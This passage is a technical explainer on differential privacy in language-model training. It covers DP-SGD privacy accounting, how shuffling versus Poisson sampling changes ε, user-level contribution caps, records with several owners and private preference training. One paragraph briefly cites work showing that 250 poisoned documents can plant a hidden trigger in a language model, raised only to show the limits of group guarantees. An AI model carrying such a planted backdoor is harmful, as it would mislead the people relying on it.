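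These accountants assume that the observer sees the model after every step. If the developer publishes only the final model, the true privacy loss could be smaller. Bok mentions proofs in which it stops growing as training continues, but they rely on restrictive assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy, such as a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function.

The example run's 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, reveal about as much about one example as a single step on the whole dataset with the same σ of 4. The single step has a Rényi divergence of α/32, or about 0.031α, and the full run has one of about 0.033α at the orders that matter. They are close because the typical privacy loss of a run grows with q√T, and 0.01 × √10,000 is 1, the same as for one step on all the data.

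### What a value of ε means

Suppose that training without one person's data has a 1% chance of producing a model with some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with a particular street address. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding the person's data can raise this probability to at most about 2.7% or lower it to no less than about 0.37%. The same rule applies to the probability that the behaviour is absent. This is useful when the behaviour is common, because multiplying a high probability by e can give more than 100%. For example, if the behaviour has a 50% probability without the person's data, adding the data can lower the probability of its absence from 50% to no less than about 18%, so the probability of the behaviour can rise to at most about 82%.

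At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981. Differential privacy then allows a behaviour that appears in 1% of models trained without a person's data to appear in nearly all models trained with it.

The same factor limits what an attacker can learn. Seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds that the person's data was in the training set by at most e^ε, apart from rare cases that δ allows. An attacker who starts at even odds can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. One who starts at one chance in a thousand can reach at most 0.27% at ε = 1 and about 75% at ε = 8. A large ε therefore still offers some protection to people whom nobody suspects of being in the data, but little to anyone the attacker already thinks is likely to be in it.

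These are limits on the worst case, and for DP-SGD a single (ε, δ) pair makes the worst case look worse than it is. To see why, treat the attack as a statistical test. The attacker can make two kinds of error: claiming that the person was in the data when they weren't (a false positive), and missing them when they were (a false negative). Differential privacy is equivalent to two limits on the error rates:

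1 − false positives ≤ e^ε · false negatives + δ

1 − false negatives ≤ e^ε · false positives + δ

At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people who were not in the data can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of those who were. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible false-negative rate for each false-positive rate. A single (ε, δ) pair bounds this curve from below with only a few straight lines, and the actual curve can lie well above them.

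With Gaussian noise, the real curve has a simple form. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen, Pandey and Awan, 2026) describes a definition based directly on this curve. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if using its output to distinguish two neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as using a single draw to distinguish two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres μ apart. A single Gaussian step on the whole dataset has μ = 1/σ. The example run comes very close to μ = 0.25, which is the value for one such step at σ = 4. The 55% limit on guessing correctly from that step therefore roughly holds for the whole run, whereas an ε of 1.08 taken alone would allow 75%.

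Presence in the data is often not what people worry about. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, extended the analysis to three other attacks: singling out a person's record, inferring an attribute such as a disease, and reconstructing the record itself. They assume an attacker who knows the entire dataset except for one record and has some prior idea of what that record contains. For all three attacks, they proved the same bound:

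success with the model ≤ 1 − f(success without it)

where f is the trade-off curve. The attacker's success without the model is called the baseline. The table applies the bound to several guarantees. The last column uses the bell-curve approximation for the example run.

| Baseline | Most at ε = 1 | Most at ε = 8 | Most for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.97% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 27% | 99.97% | 15% |
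| 50% | 82% | 99.98% | 60% |

Whatever the baseline, the example run can add at most about ten percentage points to an attacker's success.

The method of calculation matters most when ε looks high. The US Census Bureau released its 2020 state-level data with an ε of 10.6 and a δ of 10^-10. By the standard calculation, the release could raise an attacker's success rate at inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues report that an analysis based on Rényi divergence lowers this limit to 73 points, and that their own bound lowers it to 52. A 52-point increase would still be large, but their bound guarantees much more protection than the standard calculation does.

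A better bound also lets developers use less noise. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and set the noise so that a reconstruction attack could gain at most 15 points. The classifier reached 52% accuracy with the noise that the older Rényi analysis required, and 70% with the noise that their own analysis required. However, the bound depends on the baseline, so a developer who picks an unrealistically low one can make a release look safer than it is. Reporting the largest gain across all baselines avoids this.

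### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not limit what a model learns from many people. As in Dwork's example of the average height, a private model can learn a general fact that reveals something about a person whose data it never used. A private model can also reproduce an opinion that thousands of contributors share, and the guarantee does not require it to reflect the views of those who disagree.

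The guarantee also doesn't protect information about a person that sits in other people's records. If a woman tells three friends about her diagnosis and they all mention it in their messages, removing her own messages leaves three mentions of it in the data. The guarantee for her records still holds, but it doesn't cover her friends' messages. This is a serious problem for models trained on web text. Kulynych and colleagues note that sensitive facts about one person can appear in different forms across many documents, so it is often infeasible to define a privacy unit that covers a person. A single document is a more practical unit, but their bounds then measure the risk to a document.

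The guarantee also weakens for groups. For k records, ε grows to kε, as Dwork noted, but δ grows much faster. Removing the records one at a time adds another δ at each removal, and the later factors of e^ε enlarge it. The group's δ is

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k − 1)ε))

In the example run, the guarantee for a single record has ε = 1.08 and δ = 10^-6. For a group of ten records, ε rises to 10.8 and δ to about 0.025. For fourteen records, δ exceeds 1, so this version of the guarantee places no limit on their combined influence.

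The bell-curve version weakens more gently, because μ for a group of k records is k times the μ for one record. Ten records in the example run have a μ of about 2.5. An observer who starts at even odds could then tell whether the group was in the data about 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one record. Across separate training runs, μ grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of runs, because the fresh noise in each run partly cancels. An observer can therefore learn as much about a group of ten records from one run as about one record from a hundred runs.

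The guarantee must weaken somewhat as the group grows if the model is to learn anything. If a thousand records together could hardly change the outcome, a pattern that appears only in those records would hardly affect the model. But the guarantee is the same whether a thousand people independently report the same side effect or one person files a thousand false reports.

This limits the guarantee's value against sabotage. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a trigger in ordinary language models. In a run like the example, with one document as the privacy unit, a group of 250 has a μ above 60, so the theorem would not rule out the attacker succeeding almost every time. The attack might still fail, because the group bound assumes that the records' gradients are all as large as clipping allows and point in the same direction at every step, and real documents may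 fall far short of that.

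## How the sampling method changes the guarantee

The ε of 1.08 for the example run holds only if every step uses Poisson sampling, which includes each record in the batch independently with probability q. Most training systems instead shuffle the records, split them into batches of equal size, and process the batches one by one. Many reshuffle before each new epoch, or pass through the data.

Here is how the two methods might use ten records, A to J, over five steps, with an average of two records per batch (q = 0.2):

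| Step | Poisson sampling | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, G | F, B |
| 2 | D | I, D |
| 3 | A, B, H, J | J, A |
| 4 | none | C, H |
| 5 | E, G, J | E, G |

In this draw, Poisson sampling uses records B, G and J twice each and never uses C, F or I. Over five steps, Poisson sampling has a 33% chance of skipping a given record, a 41% chance of using it once and a 26% chance of using it more than once. Shuffling uses every record exactly once.

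### Why systems shuffle

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives practical reasons for shuffling. Poisson sampling fetches records from random places in the dataset, which is slow when the data doesn't fit in memory. Its batches also vary in size. JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, recompiles code when the input size changes, and Google's TPU chips need fixed-size inputs.

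Poisson sampling is much easier to analyse because each step's draw is independent of the others. Many later papers therefore followed Abadi and colleagues in shuffling the data but calculating ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Ponomareva and colleagues called this "common, though inaccurate" in a 2023 survey. Opacus, a library for private training, is one of the few exceptions and offers Poisson sampling.

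### What shuffling gives away

Shuffling can reveal which batch a record is in to someone who knows where the other records are. Suppose ten records, A to J, are shuffled into batches of two. An observer who knows which batches contain A to I will see that one batch is missing a record, so J must be in it. Poisson sampling selects each record independently, so knowing which batches contain the other nine reveals nothing about where J is.

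The observer may not need to know this in advance. Shuffling requires a fixed number of records, so Chua and colleagues compare a dataset with a copy in which one record is blank and has a gradient of zero. Suppose that A to I each contribute −1 to a batch's sum, while J contributes 1 if it is real and 0 if it is blank. Four of the five shuffled batches sum to −2. The batch containing J sums to 0 if J is real and to −1 if J is blank, so it stands out either way. If there is little noise, the observer can find J's batch and then only has to tell 0 from −1, so shuffling hides almost nothing.

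Chua and colleagues used this kind of example to prove lower bounds on the ε of shuffled training. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10^-6, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.994 for shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed, publicly known order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling barely helps. An attacker's odds can grow by a factor of at most about 7 when ε is 1.96, and about 60,000 when ε is 10.994. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

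Shuffling is worse than Poisson sampling by some measures, but it needs a smaller δ when ε is large enough, because Poisson sampling occasionally uses a record many times by chance.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the lower bounds to several epochs, both for shuffling once and for reshuffling every epoch. Models trained with shuffling and with Poisson sampling had similar accuracy at the same noise multiplier. When each method had to meet the same strict ε under its own accounting, Poisson sampling gave higher accuracy, even though the accounting for shuffling was optimistic.

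No one knows how to compute the exact ε of shuffled training. Shuffling is at least as private as training in a fixed order, and E epochs in a fixed order are as private as a single step on the whole dataset with noise multiplier σ/√E. The example run has σ = 4 and lasts 100 epochs, so the equivalent noise multiplier is 0.4, which corresponds to an ε of about 14 at δ = 10^-6. If the developer had shuffled, the true ε might be far lower than 14, but the proof that it is 1.08 wouldn't apply.

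The gap also appears in experiments. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited shuffled training by attacking it to establish a lower bound on its true ε. They trained repeatedly, with either a target record or a blank in the data, and had an attacker guess which one each run had used. They converted the attacker's error rates into the lower bound, leaving a margin for chance. For a small image classifier with a reported ε of 1.0, the bound was 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 it was only 0.96, which neither contradicts nor confirms the reported value.

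Annamalai and colleagues note that the gaps often appear only with small batches and fairly strong attackers, who can plant artificial gradients in training. The reported guarantee is still wrong in those cases, because differential privacy is supposed to hold against any attacker.

Errors in shuffling can weaken the privacy guarantee further. Some code divides the data into batches first and then shuffles only the order of the batches, so the same records always stay together. When the reported ε was 0.1, the audit found an ε of at least 1.00 for this method and 0.29 for shuffling the data only partially. The team found one or the other of these variants in 2.6% of the public code repositories they examined for non-private training.

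### Making Poisson sampling practical

One solution is to use Poisson sampling, as the proof assumes. Chua and colleagues generate Poisson batches for very large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. To keep the batch size fixed, they set a maximum well above the average batch size. They cut larger batches down to a random selection and fill smaller ones with zero-weight dummy examples. Google trained its private language model VaultGemma with such batches.

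Dropping examples from batches that exceed a maximum size weakens the privacy guarantee. Suppose the maximum is three. Step 3 in the table then has to drop one of A, B, H and J, and it drops H. If J had been blank and left out of the batch, H would have stayed. J's presence therefore adds J's gradient to the sum and removes H's, which can change the sum by 2C instead of C. In 2025, Ganesh published a tight analysis in which this doubled sensitivity weakens the guarantee only in proportion to the chance that a batch exceeds the maximum. Developers still have to keep the average batch well below the maximum.

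*Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) avoids the doubling by adding a random number of dummy points to each batch before cutting it down. The size of the padded batch can then be public. For any given size, the batch without J has one more dummy in J's place, so it differs from the batch with J in a single entry, even after the cut.

The dummies also hide the batch size. Privacy proofs for Poisson sampling assume that nobody sees it, but when many phones or computers send their gradients separately, the server can count the messages. In every setting that Feldman and colleagues tested, hiding the count with dummies raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For the batches of about 600 that Abadi and colleagues used, that would be an average of roughly 24 dummies.

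### Using every record equally often

Balls-and-bins sampling assigns each record independently to one randomly chosen batch per epoch. Each record appears exactly once, as in shuffling, but the batch sizes vary, so knowing the positions of records A to I doesn't help determine the position of J.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, identified the exact worst case for one epoch. The observer sees T noisy numbers, which are all pure noise unless J is in the data, in which case one has its centre moved by C. They used this to prove that balls-and-bins sampling is never less private than shuffling, whatever the noise, number of steps or ε. It is also more private than Poisson sampling when ε is large enough, though neither is better at every ε. They estimated the actual privacy values by simulation. On two advertising datasets, one with 46 million examples,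 all three methods gave similar accuracy at realistic noise levels.

Random allocation extends the idea to longer training by using each record in exactly k randomly chosen steps out of T. In the example run, random allocation with k = 100 uses every record 100 times. Poisson sampling also averages 100 uses per record, but about one record in twenty is used fewer than 80 or more than 120 times.

*Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) shows why a less random sampling method is often more private. When there is little noise, the main part of a record's privacy loss is the number of times training uses it divided by 2σ². Under Poisson sampling, chance can make training use a record unusually often, and the guarantee has to cover that case. Random allocation prevents this by fixing the number of uses. The paper proves that random allocation is the best choice among methods that treat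 records independently and use them equally often on average, both as the noise approaches zero and as it grows without limit. In over 60 realistic settings between these extremes, it needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling for the same guarantee, with the gains coming at low noise.

The advantage is easiest to see in short runs. *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) compares the methods over ten steps, with each record used four times on average. Under Poisson sampling, a given record has about a 5% chance of being used seven or more times, and this possibility sharply raises the Rényi divergence at high orders.

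*Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) shows when a developer can use an existing Poisson accountant for random allocation. At whole-number orders of 2 or more, the Rényi divergence for Poisson sampling is a valid upper bound for random allocation in the direction that Poisson accountants usually report, from training with the record to training without it. The same substitution isn't valid for an accountant that tracks the whole distribution of privacy loss. Random allocation always uses the record, while Poisson sampling sometimes skips it completely, so the lack of any trace is stronger evidence under random allocation that the record was never in the data.

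The safe options are to calculate the privacy loss of random allocation directly or to run the Poisson accountant with a slightly higher sampling rate. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) presents a faster way to do the direct calculation and cites an earlier analysis in which random allocation was slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings.

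Random allocation also makes training use each record equally often. Dong and Özgür mention that uneven use under Poisson sampling can raise fairness concerns. But records used equally often can still have unequal influence, and the data of someone who contributed fifty records is used fifty times as often as the data of someone who contributed one.

### A minimum amount of noise

Better sampling can't replace noise entirely. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a lower limit for one epoch of shuffled training. They measure privacy by a separation κ, the greatest distance between the trade-off curve of false negatives against false positives and the straight line that random guessing would give. A κ of 0 means perfect privacy, and a κ of about 0.71 means none. For M updates, at least one of these must hold:

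σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

For M = 10,000, σ must be at least 0.233 or κ must be at least 0.32. The noise threshold falls very slowly as training gets longer, and is still 0.165 with 100 million updates.

In the proof, the observer sees every noisy sum and knows what all the other records contributed, which allows a simple test for the remaining record. Subtracting the known contributions and dividing by the standard deviation of the noise leaves 10,000 numbers. These are all draws from a standard bell curve unless the record was included, in which case one of them comes from a curve shifted by 1/σ, which is 4.29 at the threshold. The largest of 10,000 draws from the unshifted curve exceeds 4.29 less than one time in ten, but the shifted number exceeds it half the time. An observer who starts at even odds and guesses "present" whenever any number exceeds 4.29 is right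 about 73% of the time.

Random allocation with k = 1 leads to the same test, so the same limit applies. Poisson sampling has the same noise threshold, but its minimum κ is about 63% as large because it has a 37% chance of never using the record during the epoch.

The theorem rules out privacy when σ is below the threshold, but doesn't guarantee it above the threshold. Ertan and van Dijk applied an accountant for shuffled training to a dataset of 50,000 small photographs, with batches of 128 and σ at the threshold of 0.29. The accountant gave an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25. Even this noise cut an image classifier's accuracy after ten epochs from 80.1% to 40.4%. With batches of 512 and σ at the threshold of 0.33, accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 59.8%. Ertan and van Dijk had tuned most of the settings for training without noise, so a developer who tuned them for private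 training might lose less accuracy.

Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the standard worst-case observer, who sees every update and knows every other record's contribution, and say it is "not inherent to DP-SGD as an algorithm". A real attacker usually knows much less, and a weaker definition of privacy might allow less noise. Under the standard definition, publishing only the final model doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee for Poisson sampling when the loss function can have any shape, according to a 2024 proof by Annamalai that Chua and colleagues cite.

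The noise needed for strong privacy in one epoch isn't far above the threshold. Van Dijk and Ertan (2026) derived explicit guarantees for random allocation with k = 1 in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*. Their conditions require a noise level σ of at least √(3/ln M), and usually more, where M is the number of updates. For 10,000 updates, this minimum is 0.57. With σ = 1, they need about 1.14 million updates to prove that an observer's two error rates always add up to at least 0.99, where random guessing gives 1.

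That proof is cautious. For long runs, they found numerically that the shortfall from 1 is close to

√((e^(1/σ²) − 1) / (2π(M − 1)))

With σ = 1 and 10,000 updates, this is about 0.005, so an observer who starts at even odds would be right only about 50.3% of the time. Raising σ from 0.233 to 1 therefore lowers the observer's accuracy from at least 73% to almost chance. The shortfall grows over many epochs, and van Dijk and Ertan proved that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of epochs when M is very large. They leave open how large M has to be.

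## From single records to whole people

The original form of DP-SGD limits each record's influence on the model, but what counts as a record is often arbitrary. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of a Wikipedia article, which a developer can use whole or split into paragraphs. Depending on that choice, the same ε protects either the whole article or a single paragraph. An article split into 20 paragraphs can also contribute 20 clipped gradients instead of one.

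People differ even more in how many records they supply. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of emails per sender in its training data from the Enron archive. The median sender had 2 and the average was 13.2, but one sender had 5,049. A guarantee for single records is weaker for larger groups of records, so the people who contribute the most get the least privacy and have the most room to influence the model.

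### One heavy contributor

Suppose one person wrote 100 records, nine others wrote one each, and a training step uses all 109 records with a clipping norm C of 1. If the developer clips each record's gradient, the first person can contribute up to 100 to the norm of the summed gradient, out of a maximum of 109. If the developer instead averages each person's gradients and clips the average, each person can contribute at most 1, out of a maximum of 10.

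A contribution cap, which limits how many of a person's records enter training, gives results in between:

| Method | Heavy contributor's maximum | Maximum for all ten people | Heavy contributor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip each record | 100 | 109 | 92% |
| Keep up to 5 records per person, clip each | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| Keep 1 record per person, clip it | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Average each person's gradients, clip the average | 1 | 10 | 10% |

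The last two methods allow the same share, but keeping one record per person throws away 99 of the 109 records.

These are maximums, and the heavy contributor reaches 100 units only if all 100 gradients have length 1 or more and point the same way. If they have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 10 and their average a length of about 0.1. After averaging, this person would push the model less than someone with a single gradient of length 1, even though both have the same limit.

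Clipping per person comes from federated learning, in which phones train on their own users' data and send model updates to a server. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues introduced a private version in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2018). They clipped each user's update and also capped its weight. A user with n examples gets the weight

min(n/ŵ, 1)

where ŵ is a threshold that the developer chooses. With ŵ = 10, the heavy contributor has a weight of 1 and the other nine have 0.1 each, so the heavy contributor can supply 1 unit out of 1.9, or 53%. With ŵ = 1, everyone has the same weight and the share falls to 10%.

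### Sampling examples or sampling users

A developer with all the data in one place has more freedom than a server that depends on phones being available. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to use this freedom, both of which protect everything a user contributed.

Example sampling keeps at most G examples from each user and discards the rest. It then runs ordinary DP-SGD on what remains, putting each example into a batch with probability p.

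User sampling treats each person as a single example:

1. At each step, select each user with probability q.
2. Draw up to G examples from each selected user and average their gradients.
3. Clip each user's average to length C.
4. Add the clipped averages, add noise with standard deviation σC, divide by the expected number of users and update the model.

The second method draws new examples each time it selects a user, so a prolific user's records can all enter training eventually.

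Existing accountants work for user sampling without any changes. Example sampling is harder to analyse, because one user can have several examples in the same batch. Earlier work took the guarantee for one example and applied the general rule for groups, which made ε grow exponentially with G. Charles and colleagues instead found the exact worst case for one user, in which all G gradients have length C and point the same way. Let X be how many of the user's examples are in a given batch. An observer then sees T numbers, one per step, and has to decide which of two descriptions fits them:

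- without the user, each number comes from a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation σ
- with the user, each number comes from a bell curve with centre X and standard deviation σ, with a new X at every step

X is the number of successes in G independent tries that each succeed with probability p, so it follows a binomial distribution. With G = 10 and p = 0.01, X is 0 in about 90% of steps and more than 1 in only 0.4%. The new accountant uses this distribution, and ε grows almost in proportion to G in the settings they plotted. They also proved that the result is tight, meaning that a smaller δ would be wrong for some dataset. Example sampling can therefore no longer do worse in the comparison just because its privacy loss is overestimated.

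### When each method works better

Suppose both methods compute the same number of gradients per step. If user sampling computes G gradients for each user, its batch has fewer independent contributions to outweigh the noise. But averaging a user's gradients gives a shorter gradient when they point in different directions, so the developer can lower C and add less noise. The average of G gradients of equal length is shorter by a factor of √G if they point in unrelated directions, but no shorter if they all point the same way. Charles and colleagues conjecture that when a user's gradients all point the same way and both methods use all of each user's data, example sampling never needs more noise than user sampling. They proved a weaker version of this.

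User sampling should therefore work best when each person's data is varied. One test of this estimated an average from 256 simulated users with 16 data points each. Averaging several points per user helped most when the points varied widely, more computing power was available, or ε was small.

They then fine-tuned a language model with 350 million parameters on two datasets. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, supplied about 136 million examples from 342,477 users. CC-News, a collection of news articles, supplied about 708,000 examples from 8,759 web domains, and they treated each domain as a user. Each method could compute 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 gradients per step.

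On Stack Overflow, user sampling did at least as well as example sampling in every setting, and its advantage was largest with strict privacy (a small ε) and plenty of computing power. Results on CC-News were mixed. User sampling again did well with more computing power. The paper says it also did especially well under strict privacy, but Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, list strict privacy among the cases where example sampling did better. Both methods outperformed the model that had not been fine-tuned.

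These experiments compare the two methods, but they don't provide a real privacy guarantee for either. Charles and colleagues shuffled the data but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, and they warn against doing this with sensitive data. For CC-News, they also calculated ε as if the dataset had ten times as many users as it does. When they varied this assumed number, example sampling gained more from additional users, while user sampling gained more from additional computing power.

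User sampling is also harder to adopt. Ponomareva and colleagues note that it requires changes to data loading, batching and gradient clipping, and that none of the well-known private training libraries offer it. With example sampling, a developer can cap each user's data in advance and use existing training software, as long as the privacy accounting covers users.

### Choosing the cap and the records

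A high cap on records per person keeps more data but requires more noise to protect the heaviest contributors, even if most people have only a few records. Charles and colleagues found that the median number of examples per user works well as a cap for example-level sampling. The median was about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on CC-News. This cap keeps all the data from roughly half of the users and cuts everyone else down to the same number of examples. Since the median depends on private data, the developer has to estimate it privately.

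With user sampling, adding more users to the batch usually worked better than using more examples from each user. Earlier federated experiments on Stack Overflow had used 1,000 users per step and 256 examples from each. Training with 4,096 users and 64 examples from each took about the same amount of compute and gave a better model.

The developer also has to choose which records to keep. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on ten emails per Enron sender and compared five rules for selecting them. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next piece of text, so lower is better. Keeping the longest emails gave the best result at every ε. At ε = 8, perplexity was 28.23 for the longest emails, 28.51 for a random selection and 28.70 for the shortest. On a dataset of book summaries, the selection rule made almost no difference.

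The best cap depended on the privacy level. This table gives the perplexity on the Enron emails with randomly chosen records:

| Privacy level | Up to 2 emails per sender | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 |
| ε = 3 | 32.01 | 30.92 | 31.45 |
| ε = 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 |
| No privacy | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 |

A cap of 5 emails per sender worked best at ε = 1 and ε = 3, where the extra noise required by a cap of 10 hurt the model more than the additional data helped. At ε = 8, a cap of 10 was slightly better. Even the best private result was far worse than training on two emails per sender without noise, so most of the drop in performance in this experiment came from the noise, not the cap.

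### Records with several owners

A message can contain private information about its recipient as well as its sender. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) imagine that Alice emails Bob to say she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the developer counts the email as only Alice's, Bob's user-level guarantee doesn't cover it.

One proposal is to count a record as belonging to everyone involved in it. Two datasets are then neighbours if they have the same pattern of ownership and differ only in the contents of records that involve one particular person. For email, this means someone could replace the text of every message Bob ever sent or received without much effect on the model. This definition protects what the messages contain, but not who wrote to whom. It also doesn't protect Bob if Alice writes to Carol about his surgery, because he is neither the sender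 nor the recipient.

Capping the number of records per person is much harder when a record can have several owners. If each record has one owner, the developer can choose each person's records separately, but an email shared by several people counts toward all of their caps. Finding the largest set of records that respects every cap is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve all large cases efficiently.

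Ganesh and colleagues use a greedy method instead. It sorts the records by number of owners, starting with the fewest, and goes through the list once. It keeps a record unless that would put one of the owners over the cap. Here is how it handles a version of their toy dataset of five emails, with a cap of two per person:

| Email | People involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, Bob | kept |
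| 3 | Bob, Dan | kept |
| 4 | Bob, Carol | dropped, because Bob already has two |
| 5 | Carol, Dan | kept |
| 2 | Alice, Bob, Carol | dropped, because Bob already has two |

At most three of the five emails can be kept, because Bob is involved in four of them and is allowed only two. Alice and Carol keep only one email each, although both were allowed two. Capping a well-connected person can therefore also remove the data of people who contributed little.

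The greedy method kept nearly as many abstracts as possible on a real dataset of 1.9 million scientific papers, where each record was an abstract owned by the paper's authors. With a cap of three abstracts per author, it kept 475,831. The maximum was 482,128, which is only about a quarter of the dataset.

Because the method starts with the records that have the fewest owners, it tends to select papers by one or two authors. To measure the effect of this bias, Ganesh and colleagues also trained a small language model on a random selection of the same size with the same noise. The random selection ignored the cap, so it didn't provide the same privacy. The greedy selection gave a noticeably worse model. The difference was about as large as the effect of dividing ε by 1.4 or more. Papers with many authors were at least as good for training as a random mix.

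They tried to reduce this bias by alternating between papers with few authors and papers with many. This left fewer papers, which meant more noise, and on this dataset the added noise did more harm than the bias. Someone who writes only in large teams may therefore have almost no records in training, even with the same cap as a person who writes alone.

Another variant goes through the list repeatedly and adds copies of records whose owners are still below their caps. With a cap of three, this increased the training set to 651,409 records without adding any new abstracts. Ordinary capping only reduces large contributions, but copying also raises small ones. On the abstracts, copying improved the model at every ε tested. In a simulated task, it helped only when ε was below about 1 or 2. At higher ε there is less noise, so the distortion from repeating records mattered more.

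The greedy method handles records one at a time, which takes too long for very large datasets. Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, spread the work over many machines. By default, all users share one random ordering of the records. In each round:

1. Every user who is still below the cap proposes their highest-ranked available records, up to the number they have left.
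2. The algorithm keeps each record that all of its owners proposed.
3. It removes all remaining records of anyone who has now reached the cap.

Suppose the random order of the five emails is 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. In the first round, Bob and Carol both propose email 4, and Alice, Bob and Carol all propose email 2, so the algorithm keeps both emails. Bob and Carol have now reached their caps. Every remaining email involves at least one of them, so the algorithm stops with two emails, neither of which involves Dan. With a different order, it could have kept three.

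This algorithm no longer sorts records by number of owners, though a record with many owners still needs all of them to propose it. It also allows a different cap for each person. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much data the method keeps in practice or how the selection affects a model.

### Human preferences

Developers also train language models on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. One rater may judge hundreds of pairs, and those judgments together can reveal the rater's tastes and opinions.

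Recent private methods often protect only one judgment at a time. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) protects one prompt with its answers and the rater's choice. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results close to those of ordinary training under a strict limit, but protects single records and leaves user-level privacy to future work.

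*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies raters who rank several answers at once. Its guarantee hides the position of one answer in one list. If a rater submits ten lists with ε = 1 for each, the total ε for moving one answer in every list is 10. If each list has eight answers and the rankings could change completely, the simple bound rises to 70. This paper, too, leaves a tighter analysis for whole users to future work.

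Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do protect all of one person's choices, though they treat the prompts and answers as public. They first show why a popular method, randomised response, works badly for this purpose. It flips some of the choices at random before training. If a rater makes m choices and the total limit is ε, each choice stays unchanged with probability

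e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m))

At ε = 3, the probability that randomised response leaves a label unchanged is 95% for a rater who makes one choice, 57% for one who makes 10 and 51.5%, close to a coin flip, for one who makes 50. Under the assumptions of the analysis, the error bound for randomised response grows with the square root of m, the number of choices per person, so asking each person for more choices makes the bound worse.

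The paper's own method averages each rater's gradients and checks whether most of the averages lie close together. If not, training stops. Otherwise, the method removes outliers and adds noise in proportion to the distance between the remaining averages. That distance is smaller when each average includes more choices, so the method needs less noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, with 1,800 users who made 50 choices each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those from the same model before preference training. With a model of about 2 billion parameters, their method won 39% of comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. It did better than the other private methods, but at ε = 3 all of the private methods, including theirs, made the summaries worse than no preference training. With 50 choices per user, their method added about a quarter as much noise as ordinary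 per-user clipping at ε = 8, but slightly more than ordinary clipping at ε = 1.

Removing outliers affects whose preferences count. The method always drops a rater from a step if fewer than half of the raters in the batch have gradients close to theirs. If a minority of raters consistently want something different, it could exclude them, whereas clipping would only limit their influence. It also depends on raters being fairly similar. Chua and colleagues tried the algorithm behind it on ordinary text and concluded that its assumptions may be too restrictive for real data.

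### Knowing who is who

All these methods require a way to tell which records belong to the same person. *DPolicy* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which a column gives each record a privacy ID and the software keeps at most k records per ID. A system can also use several IDs, for example to limit a user's records both per month and in total.

An ID usually identifies an account, but some people have several accounts and others share one. Ponomareva and colleagues say that true person-level privacy is essentially never possible in practice. If a system guarantees ε = 1 per account, a person with two accounts has a weaker but still useful guarantee of about ε = 2. A few mistakes about identity therefore don't remove the protection.

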